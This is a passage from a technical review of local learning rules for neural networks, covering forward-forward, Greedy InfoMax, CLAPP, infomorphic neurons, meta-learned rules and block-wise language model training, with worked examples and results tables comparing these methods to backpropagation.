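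Giannitrapani and Frezza observed this runaway growth in practice. Over ten passes through the data, goodness in the fastest-growing layer rose by a median factor of 133 on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, and 217 on CIFAR-10. With Hinton's threshold loss, it rose by less than a factor of two. But the threshold loss gave no better representations, so the runaway growth wasn't what limited accuracy.

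The sum of squares may be part of the explanation. It is the best possible score if positives and negatives produce the same patterns of activity at different strengths. For example, if 100 independent neurons have summed inputs with variance 1.2 for positives and 1 for negatives, the squares of these inputs add up to 120 and 100 on average, and the best threshold is about 109. But in the trained networks, these averages differed by at most a quarter, and positives and negatives differed mostly in their patterns of activity.

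Giannitrapani and Frezza's remedy is to measure activity relative to its usual spread on negative examples, so that enlarging the weights no longer helps. In tests on three image datasets at three depths, it raised readout accuracy by 4.1 to 7.4 points in eight of the nine combinations and by 1.6 points in the ninth. This closed between 16 and 61 percent of the gap to backpropagation. An engineer tracking only the original local losses would have had no reason to look for this improvement.

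The direction of the objective is also a convention. *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (Smith, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reversed it, so that layers respond weakly when picture and label match and strongly when they don't. The paper's five-layer network reached 95 percent accuracy on MNIST. Strong activity in a forward-forward network can therefore indicate either a match or a mismatch, and an observer has to know the training objective to tell which.

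### Predicting a nearby patch or moment

Nature supplies a different standard, since things that are close together in space or time usually belong together. Greedy InfoMax, which Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, introduced, trains each gradient-isolated block of a network to predict its own representation of a nearby part of the input. For photographs, each block does the following:

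1. Represent each of 49 overlapping patches of the picture.
2. From one patch's representation, predict the representation of a patch a few rows below.
3. Score the match between this prediction and the true patch, and between the prediction and false candidates drawn at random from the training batch.
4. Convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the true patch's share.

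If the true patch scores 2 and two false candidates score 1 and 0, the true patch's share is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If all three score the same, the loss is 1.10. The false candidates are essential because without them, a block could make perfect predictions by representing every patch identically.

This objective favours information that neighbouring patches share and random patches don't. Such "slow" features, as Löwe and colleagues call them, may include the lighting as well as the object in the picture. The speech experiments show the preference clearly. Löwe and colleagues trained networks on recordings of 251 speakers, then trained readouts to identify either the speaker or which of 41 speech sounds, called *phones*, was being spoken at that moment.

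| Training of the network | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 1.9% | 27.6% |
| Greedy InfoMax | 99.4% | 62.5% |
| Same kind of objective, trained end to end | 99.6% | 64.9% |
| Labels, trained end to end | 98.9% | 77.7% |

The speaker stays the same throughout a recording, while phones change many times a second. Both networks trained by prediction identified speakers more accurately than the network trained on labels, but were much less accurate on phones. End-to-end training made little difference, so this bias toward speaker identity comes mainly from the objective rather than from blocking gradients.

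A designer who wants the network to represent phones (speech sounds) could draw the false candidates from the same recording as the true one. All the candidates would then have the same speaker, so representing the speaker would not help identify the true one. As with forward-forward, the choice of false examples determines which information is useful to keep.

The favoured features were useful for classifying photographs. Greedy InfoMax reached 81.9 percent accuracy on STL-10, compared with 80.5 percent for its end-to-end counterpart and 71.4 percent for a network trained on the few labelled pictures.

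Greedy InfoMax still uses backpropagation within each block and has to compare several candidates at once, which a brain probably couldn't do. Illing, Ventura and colleagues simplified it into CLAPP in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions* (2020). They imagine an animal that looks at one object for a while and then makes a *saccade*, a rapid shift of gaze, to another. Each layer predicts its own next activity. The prediction should be good while the gaze is fixed and bad just after a saccade.

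Let u be the match between a layer's prediction and its actual activity. The loss is max(0, 1 − u) during fixation and max(0, 1 + u) after a saccade. If u is 0.3, the loss is 0.7 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, so learning raises u in one and lowers it in the other. Learning stops once u is above 1 or below −1 respectively. The main weight change for a connection is a product of three things:

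- a broadcast signal, the same for the whole layer, that is positive during fixation, negative after a saccade, and zero if the layer already got the case right;
- the prediction that the receiving neuron gets from other neurons;
- the local activity, meaning the input multiplied by the slope of the receiving neuron's activation function.

Every term in this product is available at the neuron. The first layer of a six-layer network learned to respond to stripes and plain colours, the third to things like grass or parts of vehicles, and the last to specific parts such as a wheel touching the road. Pictures of furry animals and vehicles formed almost separate groups in the last layer, though the network was trained without labels. It reached 73.6 percent accuracy on STL-10, compared with 81.1 percent for the end-to-end version, and blocking the gradients between layers caused most of that gap.

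CLAPP's one-bit broadcast signal determines which inputs the network treats as the same thing. In the photograph experiments, the researchers fed in patches of one photograph in order and marked a saccade whenever they switched to another photograph, although there were no actual eye movements. The network therefore learned what the parts of a photograph have in common. If the researchers had marked a saccade at every move from an animal's head to its legs, the network would have learned to tell heads from legs under the same rule.

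### Goals for single neurons

Forward-forward and CLAPP score a whole layer at a time. In *What Should a Neuron Aim For?*, Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024) instead give each neuron an objective that specifies what kind of information its output should carry. Their *infomorphic* neurons have three kinds of input. The feedforward input F comes from the picture, the lateral input L comes from other neurons in the layer, and the context input C indicates what matters for the task. In most of their experiments, C is the correct label. It is present only during training and has only a small effect on the neuron's output, so the neuron still works without it.

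The objective uses *partial information decomposition*, which sorts the information that several inputs provide about an output. With two inputs that each carry one bit, the basic cases are:

| Inputs and output | Kind of information |
|---|---|
| F and C always carry the same bit, and the output copies it | *Redundant*: either input alone is enough |
| F and C are unrelated, and the output copies F | *Unique* to F |
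| F and C are unrelated, and the output is 1 only when they differ | *Synergistic*: it takes both inputs |

Classical information theory can't separate these amounts because it provides only three equations for four unknowns (redundant, unique to F, unique to C, and synergistic), so the theorist has to add a definition of redundancy. The definition Schneider and colleagues use measures how much the probability of the actual output changes for someone who learns that F *or* C has its actual value, without learning which. This doesn't always match the everyday meaning of redundancy. In the second row of the table, that knowledge raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3, so the definition gives 0.42 bits of redundancy between F and C, even though C has nothing to do with the output.

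With three inputs there are 18 such quantities, because information can be, for example, redundant between F and C but absent from L. A nineteenth measures how random the output is. The neuron's goal is a weighted sum,

G = γ₁Π₁ + γ₂Π₂ + … + γ₁₉Π₁₉,

where each Π is one of these quantities and each γ is a weight that the designer sets. During training, a program estimates the Πs from a batch of examples and changes the neuron's own incoming connections to increase G.

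For a classification task, the natural choice is to maximise only the information that F and C share and L lacks, which is information relevant to the label that no other neuron already provides. If each neuron maximised everything the picture and the label share, all the neurons would learn much the same thing, as ten neurons trained with Oja's rule would. If a neuron maximised whatever the other neurons lack, it might encode something irrelevant to the label, such as the texture of the paper. Baldi and Sadowski's argument against deep local learning doesn't apply to the combined goal, because the hidden weights now depend on the labels.

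On MNIST, a network with 100 hidden neurons and this hand-chosen goal reached 92.8 percent accuracy. The researchers then used a search program to set all the γs, scoring each trial by the network's accuracy on validation data. Accuracy rose to 94.9 percent, about the same as backpropagation in a network of that size. With 2,000 hidden neurons, the optimised goal reached 97.5 percent and backpropagation reached 98.0 percent. The researchers had to limit each neuron in this larger network to 100 lateral connections, because larger layers with full connections stopped converging properly.

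Only a few of the γs, which could range from −1 to 1, were crucial to performance:

| Weight | Information that it rewards or penalises |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | Shared by picture and label, but not available from other neurons |
| −0.99 | Shared by picture and other neurons, but not by the label |
| 0.33 | Shared by all three |
| −0.97 | Available only by combining the picture with either the label or the other neurons |

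The first line is the hand-chosen goal. The third shows that some duplication of relevant information helps, which the researchers' intuition had missed.

Schneider and colleagues describe the network as interpretable at the level of the neuron, though they note that they mean this in an unusual sense. A reader can learn from the table what kind of information each hidden neuron has learned to carry. The goal makes the designer's intention clear, but every hidden neuron has the same one, so the table doesn't show that one neuron responds to loops and another to vertical strokes, or whether a neuron relies on an accidental feature of the training pictures. Any feature that coincides with the label in the training data, such as a smudge on every 7, counts as shared information and is rewarded just as the digit's shape is.

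### Searching for the rule

When the search program set the γs by validation accuracy, a measure of the whole network's performance came back in. It didn't train the connections directly, but it selected the goal that did. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, the November 2026 paper that learns a loss for each layer, makes this arrangement explicit, with one training loop inside another:

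1. List simple products of quantities available to each layer, such as its inputs, weights and outputs, with at most four factors in each. In the main experiments a layer could also use quantities from the next layer up.
2. Give each product a coefficient. The weighted sum is that layer's local loss.
3. Start with random weights and train a small network on these local losses alone, for up to 500 steps.
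4. Measure the global loss of the trained network.
5. Use backpropagation through the whole training run to work out how each coefficient affected that global loss, and adjust the coefficients.
6. Repeat thousands of times with new random weights.

In the classification experiment, the method trained 512 copies of the network at once and adjusted the coefficients according to the 64 that did worst. This discourages rules that work only from a lucky start. The finished rule needs neither the global loss nor backpropagation through the whole network.

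Most earlier attempts to *meta-learn* a rule (to learn how to learn) used a second neural network to compute the weight changes, which can express almost any rule but is hard for people to read. Other researchers searched only among variants of Hebb's rule. The new method produces a formula. In the classification experiment, some of the largest terms in the first layer's loss reward strong outputs, as Hebb's rule does, and others restrain them, somewhat like the correction in Oja's rule. Other terms contain the second layer's activity, which lets the first layer adapt to what the second is learning. The upper two layers' losses contain the product of the correct label and the network's output, which gives those layers direct information about the task.

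The test networks were tiny. Each had three layers and received one row of 28 pixels from an MNIST digit, with its sign flipped at random so that no linear method could solve the task. The method found its rule on the digits 0 to 4. The researchers then used the rule to train new networks from scratch on the digits 5 to 9:

| Training of the first layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 71% |
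| Fixed principal components | 68% |
| Discovered rule | 67% |
| Fixed independent components | 65% |
| Fixed random weights | 63% |

All three layers of the discovered-rule network used the rule, while backpropagation trained the upper two layers of the other networks. So the rule still has an effect on digits that were not used in the search, and it makes the first layer better than a random one. But it closed only half the gap between random weights and backpropagation, and the principal components that Sanger's rule would find did slightly better.

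The rule also worked on rows from pictures of clothing, although performance slipped towards the end of training. The rule's formula contains no fixed layer size, so in principle it applies to a network of any width, but changing the width caused more trouble than changing the data. When the researchers doubled the first layer from 16 neurons to 32, the rule still worked in part, but performance fell and training became less stable.

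The infomorphic goal, which describes information instead of particular products of weights and activities, travelled better. Weights chosen for 100 neurons on MNIST still worked with 2,000, once the researchers had limited the lateral connections. In a 100-neuron network on CIFAR-10, the MNIST goal reached 41.1 percent, a goal optimised for CIFAR-10 reached 42.5, and backpropagation reached 42.2. (With all three so low and so close together, this is a lenient test.)

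If the global objective is used only in the search for rules, nothing corrects the network when a rule stops serving that objective on new data or in a new network. The local losses could keep falling while performance on the task got worse. To detect this, engineers have to measure the global loss again in the new setting.

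## Whether locally trained layers work together

A network can fail at its task although every layer in it succeeds at its own. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, showed how large the failure can be. They cut ResNet-32, an image classifier with 32 layers, into blocks, gave each block its own small classifier and the correct labels, and let no gradient pass between blocks. The more blocks they made, the more mistakes the whole network made on CIFAR-10:

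| Number of blocks | 1 (end to end) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.4% | 10.3% | 16.1% | 21.2% | 24.6% |

Linear readouts from the first few layers of the locally trained network classified pictures far more accurately than readouts from the same layers of the end-to-end network. But the locally trained network improved little in its later layers, while the end-to-end network kept improving up to its last layer and ended up more accurate.

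### What an early layer throws away

*End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) gives a small example of how this can happen. Each data point has two coordinates. Class A points lie on a circle of radius 3, mostly to the right of the centre, and class B points lie on a circle of radius 1, mostly to the left. Distance from the centre separates the classes perfectly, but the first layer can only take weighted sums of the coordinates, and its local classifier can only draw a straight line. Together they can do no better than check whether a point is to the left or right, which classifies about 92 percent of the points correctly.

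The vertical coordinate does not help with that check, because each class spreads evenly above and below the centre. Keeping it therefore does not lower the local loss, and a penalty on large weights shrinks the vertical weights to zero. The points (0, 3) and (0, 1) belong to different classes, but both now reach the second layer as 0. A second layer that could compute distances would have distinguished them if it had received the vertical coordinate. In end-to-end training, its errors on such points would have increased the vertical weights again.

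Wang and colleagues call this *information collapse*, and they looked for it in ResNet-32. They estimated how much each layer retained by training one extra network to reconstruct the picture from the layer's activity and another to predict the picture's label. With end-to-end training, the layers gradually discarded detail about the picture but kept information about the label. The separately trained blocks lost both, mostly in the first few blocks.

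Sakamoto and Sato tested the same idea by trying to repair a ResNet50 that they had trained layer by layer to 89.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They kept its early layers and retrained the rest end to end. Accuracy rose only to 90.8 percent, compared with 94.8 percent for a network trained end to end from the start. The early layers, which had looked best, therefore caused most of the gap.

One remedy is to train early blocks to keep information. Wang and colleagues gave each block a larger local classifier and a second objective, reconstructing the original image. With 16 blocks, the error fell from 24.6 to 12.8 percent. The larger classifier probably accounts for much of the improvement, since a similar method without the reconstruction objective reached 16.2 percent.

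Sakamoto and Sato rewarded each layer for keeping its activity statistically dependent on the picture. This increased the dependence but lowered accuracy. A layer can keep all the information by copying its input, without learning anything. They also found that end-to-end training gives layers different roles, with the middle layers compressing the picture and the last ones staying closely tied to the label. Layers that all had the same local goal behaved alike, with or without the extra reward. Keeping information is therefore necessary, but it doesn't determine what each layer should do with that information.

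An early layer can also keep a feature but distort it slightly. Suppose a neuron's output is shape (again +1 for round and −1 for square) plus 0.2 times brightness. If the neuron's local goal is to tell round from square, the sign of its output is right while brightness is between −5 and 5, so the local loss does little to remove the brightness term. A later layer that has to judge how rounded a square's corners are needs shape without brightness, but it receives only the sum. With backpropagation, that layer's errors would vary with brightness, and the gradient passed back to the neuron would reduce the 0.2.

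Allen-Zhu and Li named this process *backward feature correction* in 2020. According to *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, they proved that layer-by-layer training can't match end-to-end training for some restricted classes of functions, because only joint training with the higher layers corrects such errors.

### Inputs that keep moving

Layers usually train at the same time, so every update to one layer changes the inputs of the next. In the earlier two-weight network, the hidden activity and the output each have a target of 2. The hidden activity starts at 0.5, which makes 4 the best value for w₂, so w₂ begins to rise from 2. But as the hidden activity grows, the best value for w₂ falls towards 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, w₂ starts to fall after four steps, and the output rises to 2.63 after nine. The second layer's loss falls almost to zero, then climbs to 0.2 before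 falling again.

*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) examines whether locally trained layers work together in the forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. Wu, Liu and Chen prove that the average local loss falls quickly at first, but they guarantee only that it comes within some distance of its best value. In a toy model with 2 to 16 layers, the losses fell quickly for about 1,000 steps, then slowed near a floor that depended on depth.

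The guarantee holds only while the weights stay near their starting values. This is most plausible in very wide networks, whose weights hardly need to change. Wu and colleagues don't show that it still holds during long training in which a network learns new features, the kind of training that matters in practice. The proof gives only an upper limit on the floor, so a real network may do better.

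In the two-weight example, the problem ends once the first layer settles. A natural test is therefore to train the first block to completion and freeze it before starting the next. Wang and colleagues did this with a 110-layer network and their reconstruction method. With four blocks, the error was 8.4 percent, compared with 7.3 percent when the blocks trained together and 6.5 percent for end-to-end training. Because the error rose slightly when the inputs were held still, moving inputs can't be the main cause of the gap between local and end-to-end training in that network.

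### Representations that grow alike

Wu and colleagues' second explanation is that the representations of different pictures become more alike with each layer. Suppose the representations of two pictures have a similarity of 0.2, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and each layer halves the remaining distance to 1. After ten more layers the similarity is 0.9992, which leaves a readout almost no difference to use to tell the pictures apart.

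Under a forward-forward objective, nothing counteracts the tendency of different pictures' representations to become nearly identical. A layer's correction for each picture depends on that picture's representation, so nearly identical representations lead to nearly identical corrections. With backpropagation, if two such pictures need different answers, their errors at the output differ, and those errors travel back to the layer that merged the representations.

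The proof that similarity rises exponentially with depth assumes that the layers' weights are independent random draws from one distribution and that the representations are already fairly close to the collapsed state. Trained layers needn't satisfy either condition. An experiment by Wu and colleagues provides better evidence. They divided the same 12-layer network into blocks of different sizes, gave each block a forward-forward objective, and let gradients flow within blocks but not between them. Diversity here is the *effective rank* of a layer's error signals, roughly the number of independent directions in which they push. Four equally strong directions give a value of 4, while two directions with strengths 9 and 1 give 1.2.

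| Blocks in the 12-layer network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Diversity of error signals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks of 1 layer | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| 6 blocks of 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 4 blocks of 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 3 blocks of 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 2 blocks of 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 1 block of 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% | 31.7 |

The table separates two causes of lost accuracy that most comparisons mix together. The single-block network has no isolation, so its 7-point deficit against ordinary backpropagation comes from the forward-forward objective. The other 26 points between the top and bottom rows come from blocking gradients. Diversity explains only part of those 26 points, since accuracy rises by 14 points between six blocks and three while diversity stays at about 5.

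In a smaller network, Wu and colleagues directly increased the diversity of the updates by making each update equally strong in all its directions. This raised the accuracy of the forward-forward network from 47.4 to 57.7 percent, and that of the network trained with backpropagation from 77.6 to 79.0 percent. Low diversity therefore hurts accuracy, but correcting it still left the forward-forward network 21 points behind.

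### How large the gap is on images

Poor results might reflect weak versions of forward-forward, so Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, built a strong version and compared it with backpropagation, using the same network design and training recipe. Each layer in the forward-forward version squares its activations, averages the squares over regions of the image, and uses a fixed random readout to turn the averages into class scores. The layer's loss compares those scores with the correct label.

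| | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen's forward-forward network | 91.33% | 67.28% |
| Backpropagation, same design | 93.73% | 73.21% |
| Gap | 2.40 points | 5.93 points |

Chen reports the best test accuracy each method reached at any point in training. This inflates the absolute figures but shouldn't affect the gaps much. A second run gave nearly the same gaps.

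The gap could be larger on CIFAR-100 because it has more classes or because the classes are harder to tell apart. Its pictures also have 20 broader labels, such as "fish" for several species, so Chen trained on both sets of labels. The gap was 8.0 points with the broad labels and 11.4 with the fine ones. Neither run had finished improving, so this only hints that fine distinctions are the problem. On artificial data the trend went the other way, and the forward-forward network led by 2 points with 50 classes. A developer who tested only on artificial data would have expected local training to do better as tasks grew.

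On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, a deeper version of Chen's network reached 49.4 percent. A larger network of a different design, trained by backpropagation without labels, had reached 75.6 percent with a linear readout. A later method from the same family as Chen's reached 73.0 percent with another network, so what Chen calls a real-data ceiling applies to one method at most.

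The two networks differ in whether gradients pass between layers, in the local objective, and in whether the readouts learn, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap, as Chen acknowledges. Chen found that the last three layers of the forward-forward network disagreed with one another on only 3 to 6 percent of test pictures, which fits the pattern of later layers adding little.

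The amount of information each layer receives about the final task seems to matter a great deal. In Wu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, networks whose layers learned only to separate real examples from false ones reached 31 to 42 percent accuracy. Local methods that gave every layer richer class information came within 5 to 8 percentage points of backpropagation.

### Very wide networks

Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, found conditions under which the gap disappears. They reasoned that a wider layer would discard less information that later layers might use. They trained four- and eight-layer networks of various widths, either end to end or one layer at a time, freezing each layer before training the next.

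The objective, Barlow Twins, uses no labels. It takes two altered versions of each photograph, rewards each output for matching across the two, and penalises outputs that duplicate one another. To test the learned representations, the researchers classified each photograph using the labels of the photographs with the most similar representations.

Widening the four-layer network 32-fold raised accuracy by 14.8 points for layer-by-layer training and 8.0 points for end-to-end training. Layer-by-layer training was less accurate at the original width, about equal at 16 times that width, and more accurate at 32 times in all three runs. Widening the eight-layer network 16-fold raised accuracy by 12.0 points for layer-by-layer training and 0.1 points for end-to-end training, which left the two methods almost equal.

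Part of this difference comes from the end-to-end network losing accuracy late in training. In one run at the greatest width, it reached 77.4 percent after 260 passes through the data, then fell to 75.4 percent by the end, while the layer-by-layer network peaked at 78.3 percent and stayed near there. If the researchers had stopped each run at its best point, the difference in the four-layer network would have been small, and the eight-layer network would still have done better with end-to-end training.

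The decline wasn't visible in the end-to-end network's training loss. At the greatest width, that network had a lower final loss than the layer-by-layer network but classified less accurately. Agreement between two altered photographs is a proxy for what the researchers wanted, and beyond some point, improving the proxy stopped helping. Backpropagation is very effective at coordinating the layers to reduce the loss it is given, but when that loss only roughly matches the goal, a less effective method can produce better results.

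The result also held with Barlow Twins on CIFAR-100. With SimCLR, another objective based on altered photographs, the gap between local and end-to-end training shrank as the networks got wider, but end-to-end training kept a small lead. So far the result has held only in small networks on small images.

### Language models in blocks

A language model's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over a text. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* measures how much isolation raises this loss in models with about 125 million and 400 million parameters. The researchers cut each model into two or four blocks. Every block but the last had a temporary local head that predicted the next token, and the last used the model's real output. End-to-end training reached a loss of 2.771 for the smaller model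 and 2.418 for the larger, and the table shows how far the whole model's loss rose above these values.

| Local head | 125M, 2 blocks | 125M, 4 blocks | 400M, 2 blocks | 400M, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feedforward network | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| The same plus a transformer layer | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| As above, and the first block also predicts the token after next | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.062 |

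An increase of 0.075 means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability about 7 percent lower. In every case, the increase is more than twice as large with four blocks as with two. The researchers trained each configuration once, and repeated runs can differ by about 0.0025, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

In the four-block models that predicted only the next token, the first block's loss was almost as low as the entire stack's, so the three blocks above it added little. The researchers call this *representation myopia*. Each block works as a complete next-token predictor and does little to prepare features for later blocks. A stronger head lowered every block's loss, but the losses stayed close together. The pattern resembles the one in ResNet-32, though it doesn't prove that the early blocks have discarded information.

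Training a block to also predict two tokens ahead gives it a goal beyond its immediate task, and the effect depended on the block's position. In the 400M model with four blocks, adding this goal to the first block reduced the penalty from isolation from 0.075 to 0.062, but adding it to every block except the last raised the penalty to 0.086. The researchers suggest that the first block has many layers above it that can use the extra information, while a block near the output loses precision that the few remaining layers cannot recover. Designers may therefore need different local objectives at different depths.

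The gap between local training and backpropagation doesn't always shrink as models grow. Wu and colleagues trained language models of 7 million to 124 million parameters and compared *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss (lower is better). With a next-token loss at each layer, perplexity was 1.20 times backpropagation's in the smallest model and 1.51 times in the largest. With a forward-forward objective, the ratio rose from 3.7 to 9.2. But their smallest model had two layers and their largest had 12, so the larger models also had more boundaries between separately trained layers. In the 125M and 400M models, the number of blocks stayed fixed, and with four blocks the gap shrank slightly with size.

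### Sharing the final readout

*SOLO* extends block-wise pretraining to models with 2 billion parameters. Its method starts by splitting the gradient that reaches a block into three factors. For backpropagation and for local learning, respectively, they are

g = Mᵀ Wᵀ δ and ĝ = Jᵀ Wₖᵀ δₖ.

From right to left, the factors are:

1. The *residual* δ is the predicted probability of each token minus the correct answer. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct, the residual is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). An early block with a worse prediction might have a residual of (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3).
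2. The *readout* W is the table of weights that turns the last layer's activity into a score for every token. Used in reverse, it turns errors about tokens into a direction in which the activity should move.
3. The *path* M carries that direction back through all the later blocks. In local learning, J carries it back only through the block's own small head.

Ordinary local learning replaces the residual, the path and the readout with local versions. The residual and the path have to be local, because computing the real ones requires waiting for the later blocks to process the current text. The readout is a set of stored weights, so a block can use the real one without waiting. SOLO therefore gives every block a read-only copy of the final readout from the previous training step. Only the loss at the real output changes the original readout, and each block still trains its own head.

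The researchers trained 24-layer models on 15 billion tokens and measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Parameters | Backpropagation | SOLO, 2 blocks | SOLO, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 |

As the models grow, the gap shrinks from 11 to 6 percent with four blocks and from 3.6 to 3.1 percent with two. Average accuracy on six tests of language and reasoning stayed within one point of backpropagation throughout. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the largest had the least training for its size, which might have helped narrow the gap. At the two smaller sizes, though, the gap appeared early in training and then stayed nearly constant, so longer training may not widen it. The comparison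 also doesn't account for the extra computation in SOLO's local heads, which is 11 to 13 percent with two blocks.

Sharing the readout explains only part of this success. With two blocks and a separate learned readout for each, perplexity was 29.47 at 340 million parameters and 22.73 at 1.3 billion, about 0.4 worse than SOLO. Tests on a 40-million-parameter model measured how closely the local gradients matched the direction of backpropagation's, with 1 being a perfect match. The average was 0.32 with random readouts, 0.52 with separate learned ones and 0.70 with the shared one, and perplexity improved in the same order.

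A further test suggests why sharing helps. The researchers gave each block the final readout but rotated it differently for each one, which changed its coordinates but not its content. With the simplest heads, perplexity rose from 76.2 to 89.4, worse than the 81.7 with separate learned readouts. Each block in a transformer adds its result to the activity it receives, so a block that uses different coordinates from its neighbours first has to convert between them. The shared readout gives the blocks a common set of coordinates. In image classifiers, which have far fewer possible answers, sharing the readout brought no consistent benefit.

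The copy also passes information from the top of the network to the bottom. It carries no error signal from the current text, but the final loss on all earlier text has shaped it. SOLO's blocks are therefore less independent than blocks with separate readouts, and they perform better.

### Blocks with a different goal

All these next-token models still relied heavily on the methods they were meant to replace. Ordinary backpropagation trained each block internally, through as many as 12 layers in the two-block models, and each block was given the whole model's target, the next token. The results show that designers can stop gradients between large blocks with a modest loss in performance, but not that a network will learn a task that its blocks weren't given.

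An experiment in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* comes closer to that situation. The researchers split the 125M model into two blocks and replaced the first block's next-token objective with a contrastive one like that of Greedy InfoMax. The first block was trained to pick out its own future activations from false candidates taken from elsewhere in the same text.

A transformer's activity carries information about each token's position, so the block could find the right candidate by position alone. It stopped representing the content of the text and encoded position instead. Its local loss fell to 0.28, compared with 8.3 for guessing. The second block still had the real target but received almost no useful input, and the model's loss was 7.33 when the researchers stopped the run. That corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,500 for the correct token, compared with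 1 in 16 for end-to-end training.

The researchers then drew the false candidates from the same position in other texts, so that position alone could no longer identify the right one. They also restored the first block's next-token goal alongside the contrastive one. The contrastive loss fell to about 0.5, though a block that used only position could not have brought it below about 2.8. This time the block combined position with a rough fingerprint of the document, much as Greedy InfoMax's speech network had relied on the speaker's identity. The next-token goal prevented a collapse, but the penalty for isolation was now 0.154, compared with 0.028 for a similar block that had only the next-token goal.

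False candidates without either clue might still make the contrastive goal work, though the researchers didn't try any. In both runs, the first block's contrastive loss looked excellent, and the problem was visible only in the loss at the model's real output.

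## Steering with reward, target and innate signals

The block that learned to encode position had an objective that its designers fixed before training, and nothing corrected it during training. Designers can also send signals to a local learner while it learns. These signals differ mainly in how much information they carry for each neuron. A reward is a single number that every neuron receives, while a target for the output can give each neuron its own error if the network has some way to pass errors back.

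### One reward for every neuron

The simplest way to use a reward is to multiply it into Hebb's rule. The result is a *three-factor rule*:

Δw = η × input activity × output activity × shared signal.

The first two factors are available at the connection. The third reaches every connection in the same form, as a burst of dopamine might.

In this crude form, the rule can push weights the wrong way. In the two-weight network with a target of 2, w₁ starts too small. If the reward is minus the loss, it starts at −0.5. With an input of 1 and a hidden activity of 0.5, w₁ changes by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.025. The poor output made the reward negative, so the rule weakened a connection that needed to grow. The reward measures how good the output was, but not which direction of change would improve it.

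Random fluctuations in a neuron's activity can supply the direction of the weight change. The rule uses the difference between the activity and its average. If the reward tends to be higher when the neuron is more active than usual, its active inputs grow stronger. *Learning efficient task-dependent representations with synaptic plasticity* (Bredenberg, Simoncelli and Savin, 2020) derives a rule of this kind. It multiplies the reward by how far the product of two neurons' activities is above or below its average for that input, and adds weight decay. In the paper's model, noise in the neurons makes learning slower and less accurate, but the rule wouldn't work without it.

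*Node perturbation* makes the trial and error explicit. In the standard version, which Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad (2023) describe in *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, training works like this:

1. Run the network on an example and measure the loss.
2. Run it again, adding a small random number ξ to each neuron's summed input.
3. Broadcast the change in the loss, δL, to every neuron.
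4. Change each weight by −η × δL × (ξ/σ²) × input, where ξ is the noise at the receiving neuron and σ² is the variance of the noise.

Each neuron's weights move in the direction of its own noise if the loss fell, and in the opposite direction if it rose. In the two-weight network, adding 0.01 to the hidden neuron raises the output to 1.02 and lowers the loss by 0.0198. With σ equal to 0.01, the estimated gradient for w₁ is −1.98, close to the −2 that backpropagation gives.

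That estimate is good because only one neuron was noisy. Suppose instead that the noise is +0.005 at the hidden neuron and −0.015 at the output neuron. The output falls to 0.995 and the loss rises by 0.005. The rule therefore lowers w₁ even though the hidden neuron's noise was helpful, because the output neuron's noise outweighed it and the broadcast signal carries only the total effect.

With 1,000 noisy neurons, nearly all of the change in the loss comes, for any one neuron, from the noise at the others. The estimated gradient always lies along the noise pattern, which is a random direction in 1,000 dimensions. The cosine between a random direction and the true gradient has a typical size of 1/√1000, or about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees. The update follows the noise pattern or its opposite, whichever points downhill, so a small enough step still lowers the loss, but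 most of each step is perpendicular to the true gradient.

Averaging over trials improves the cosine slowly. For k trials the typical cosine is about 1/√(1 + 999/k), which is 0.30 for 100 trials and 0.71 for 1,000. Reaching 0.95 takes more than 9,000 trials. Adding noise to each weight instead of each neuron makes the estimate noisier, because a layer has many more weights than neurons. According to *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026), the extra variance in the updates grows in proportion to the number of neurons with noise on the neurons, and to the square of that number with noise on the weights.

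### Whether one signal is enough

Many neuroscientists doubt that a shared signal could train a large network. *Dis-inhibitory neuronal circuits can control the sign of synaptic plasticity* (Rossbroich and Zenke, 2023) cites arguments that such a signal is not enough to learn complicated functions, and that each neuron needs finer control over whether its connections strengthen or weaken. Dalm and colleagues cite earlier work in which node perturbation needed 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation, and the weights often exploded.

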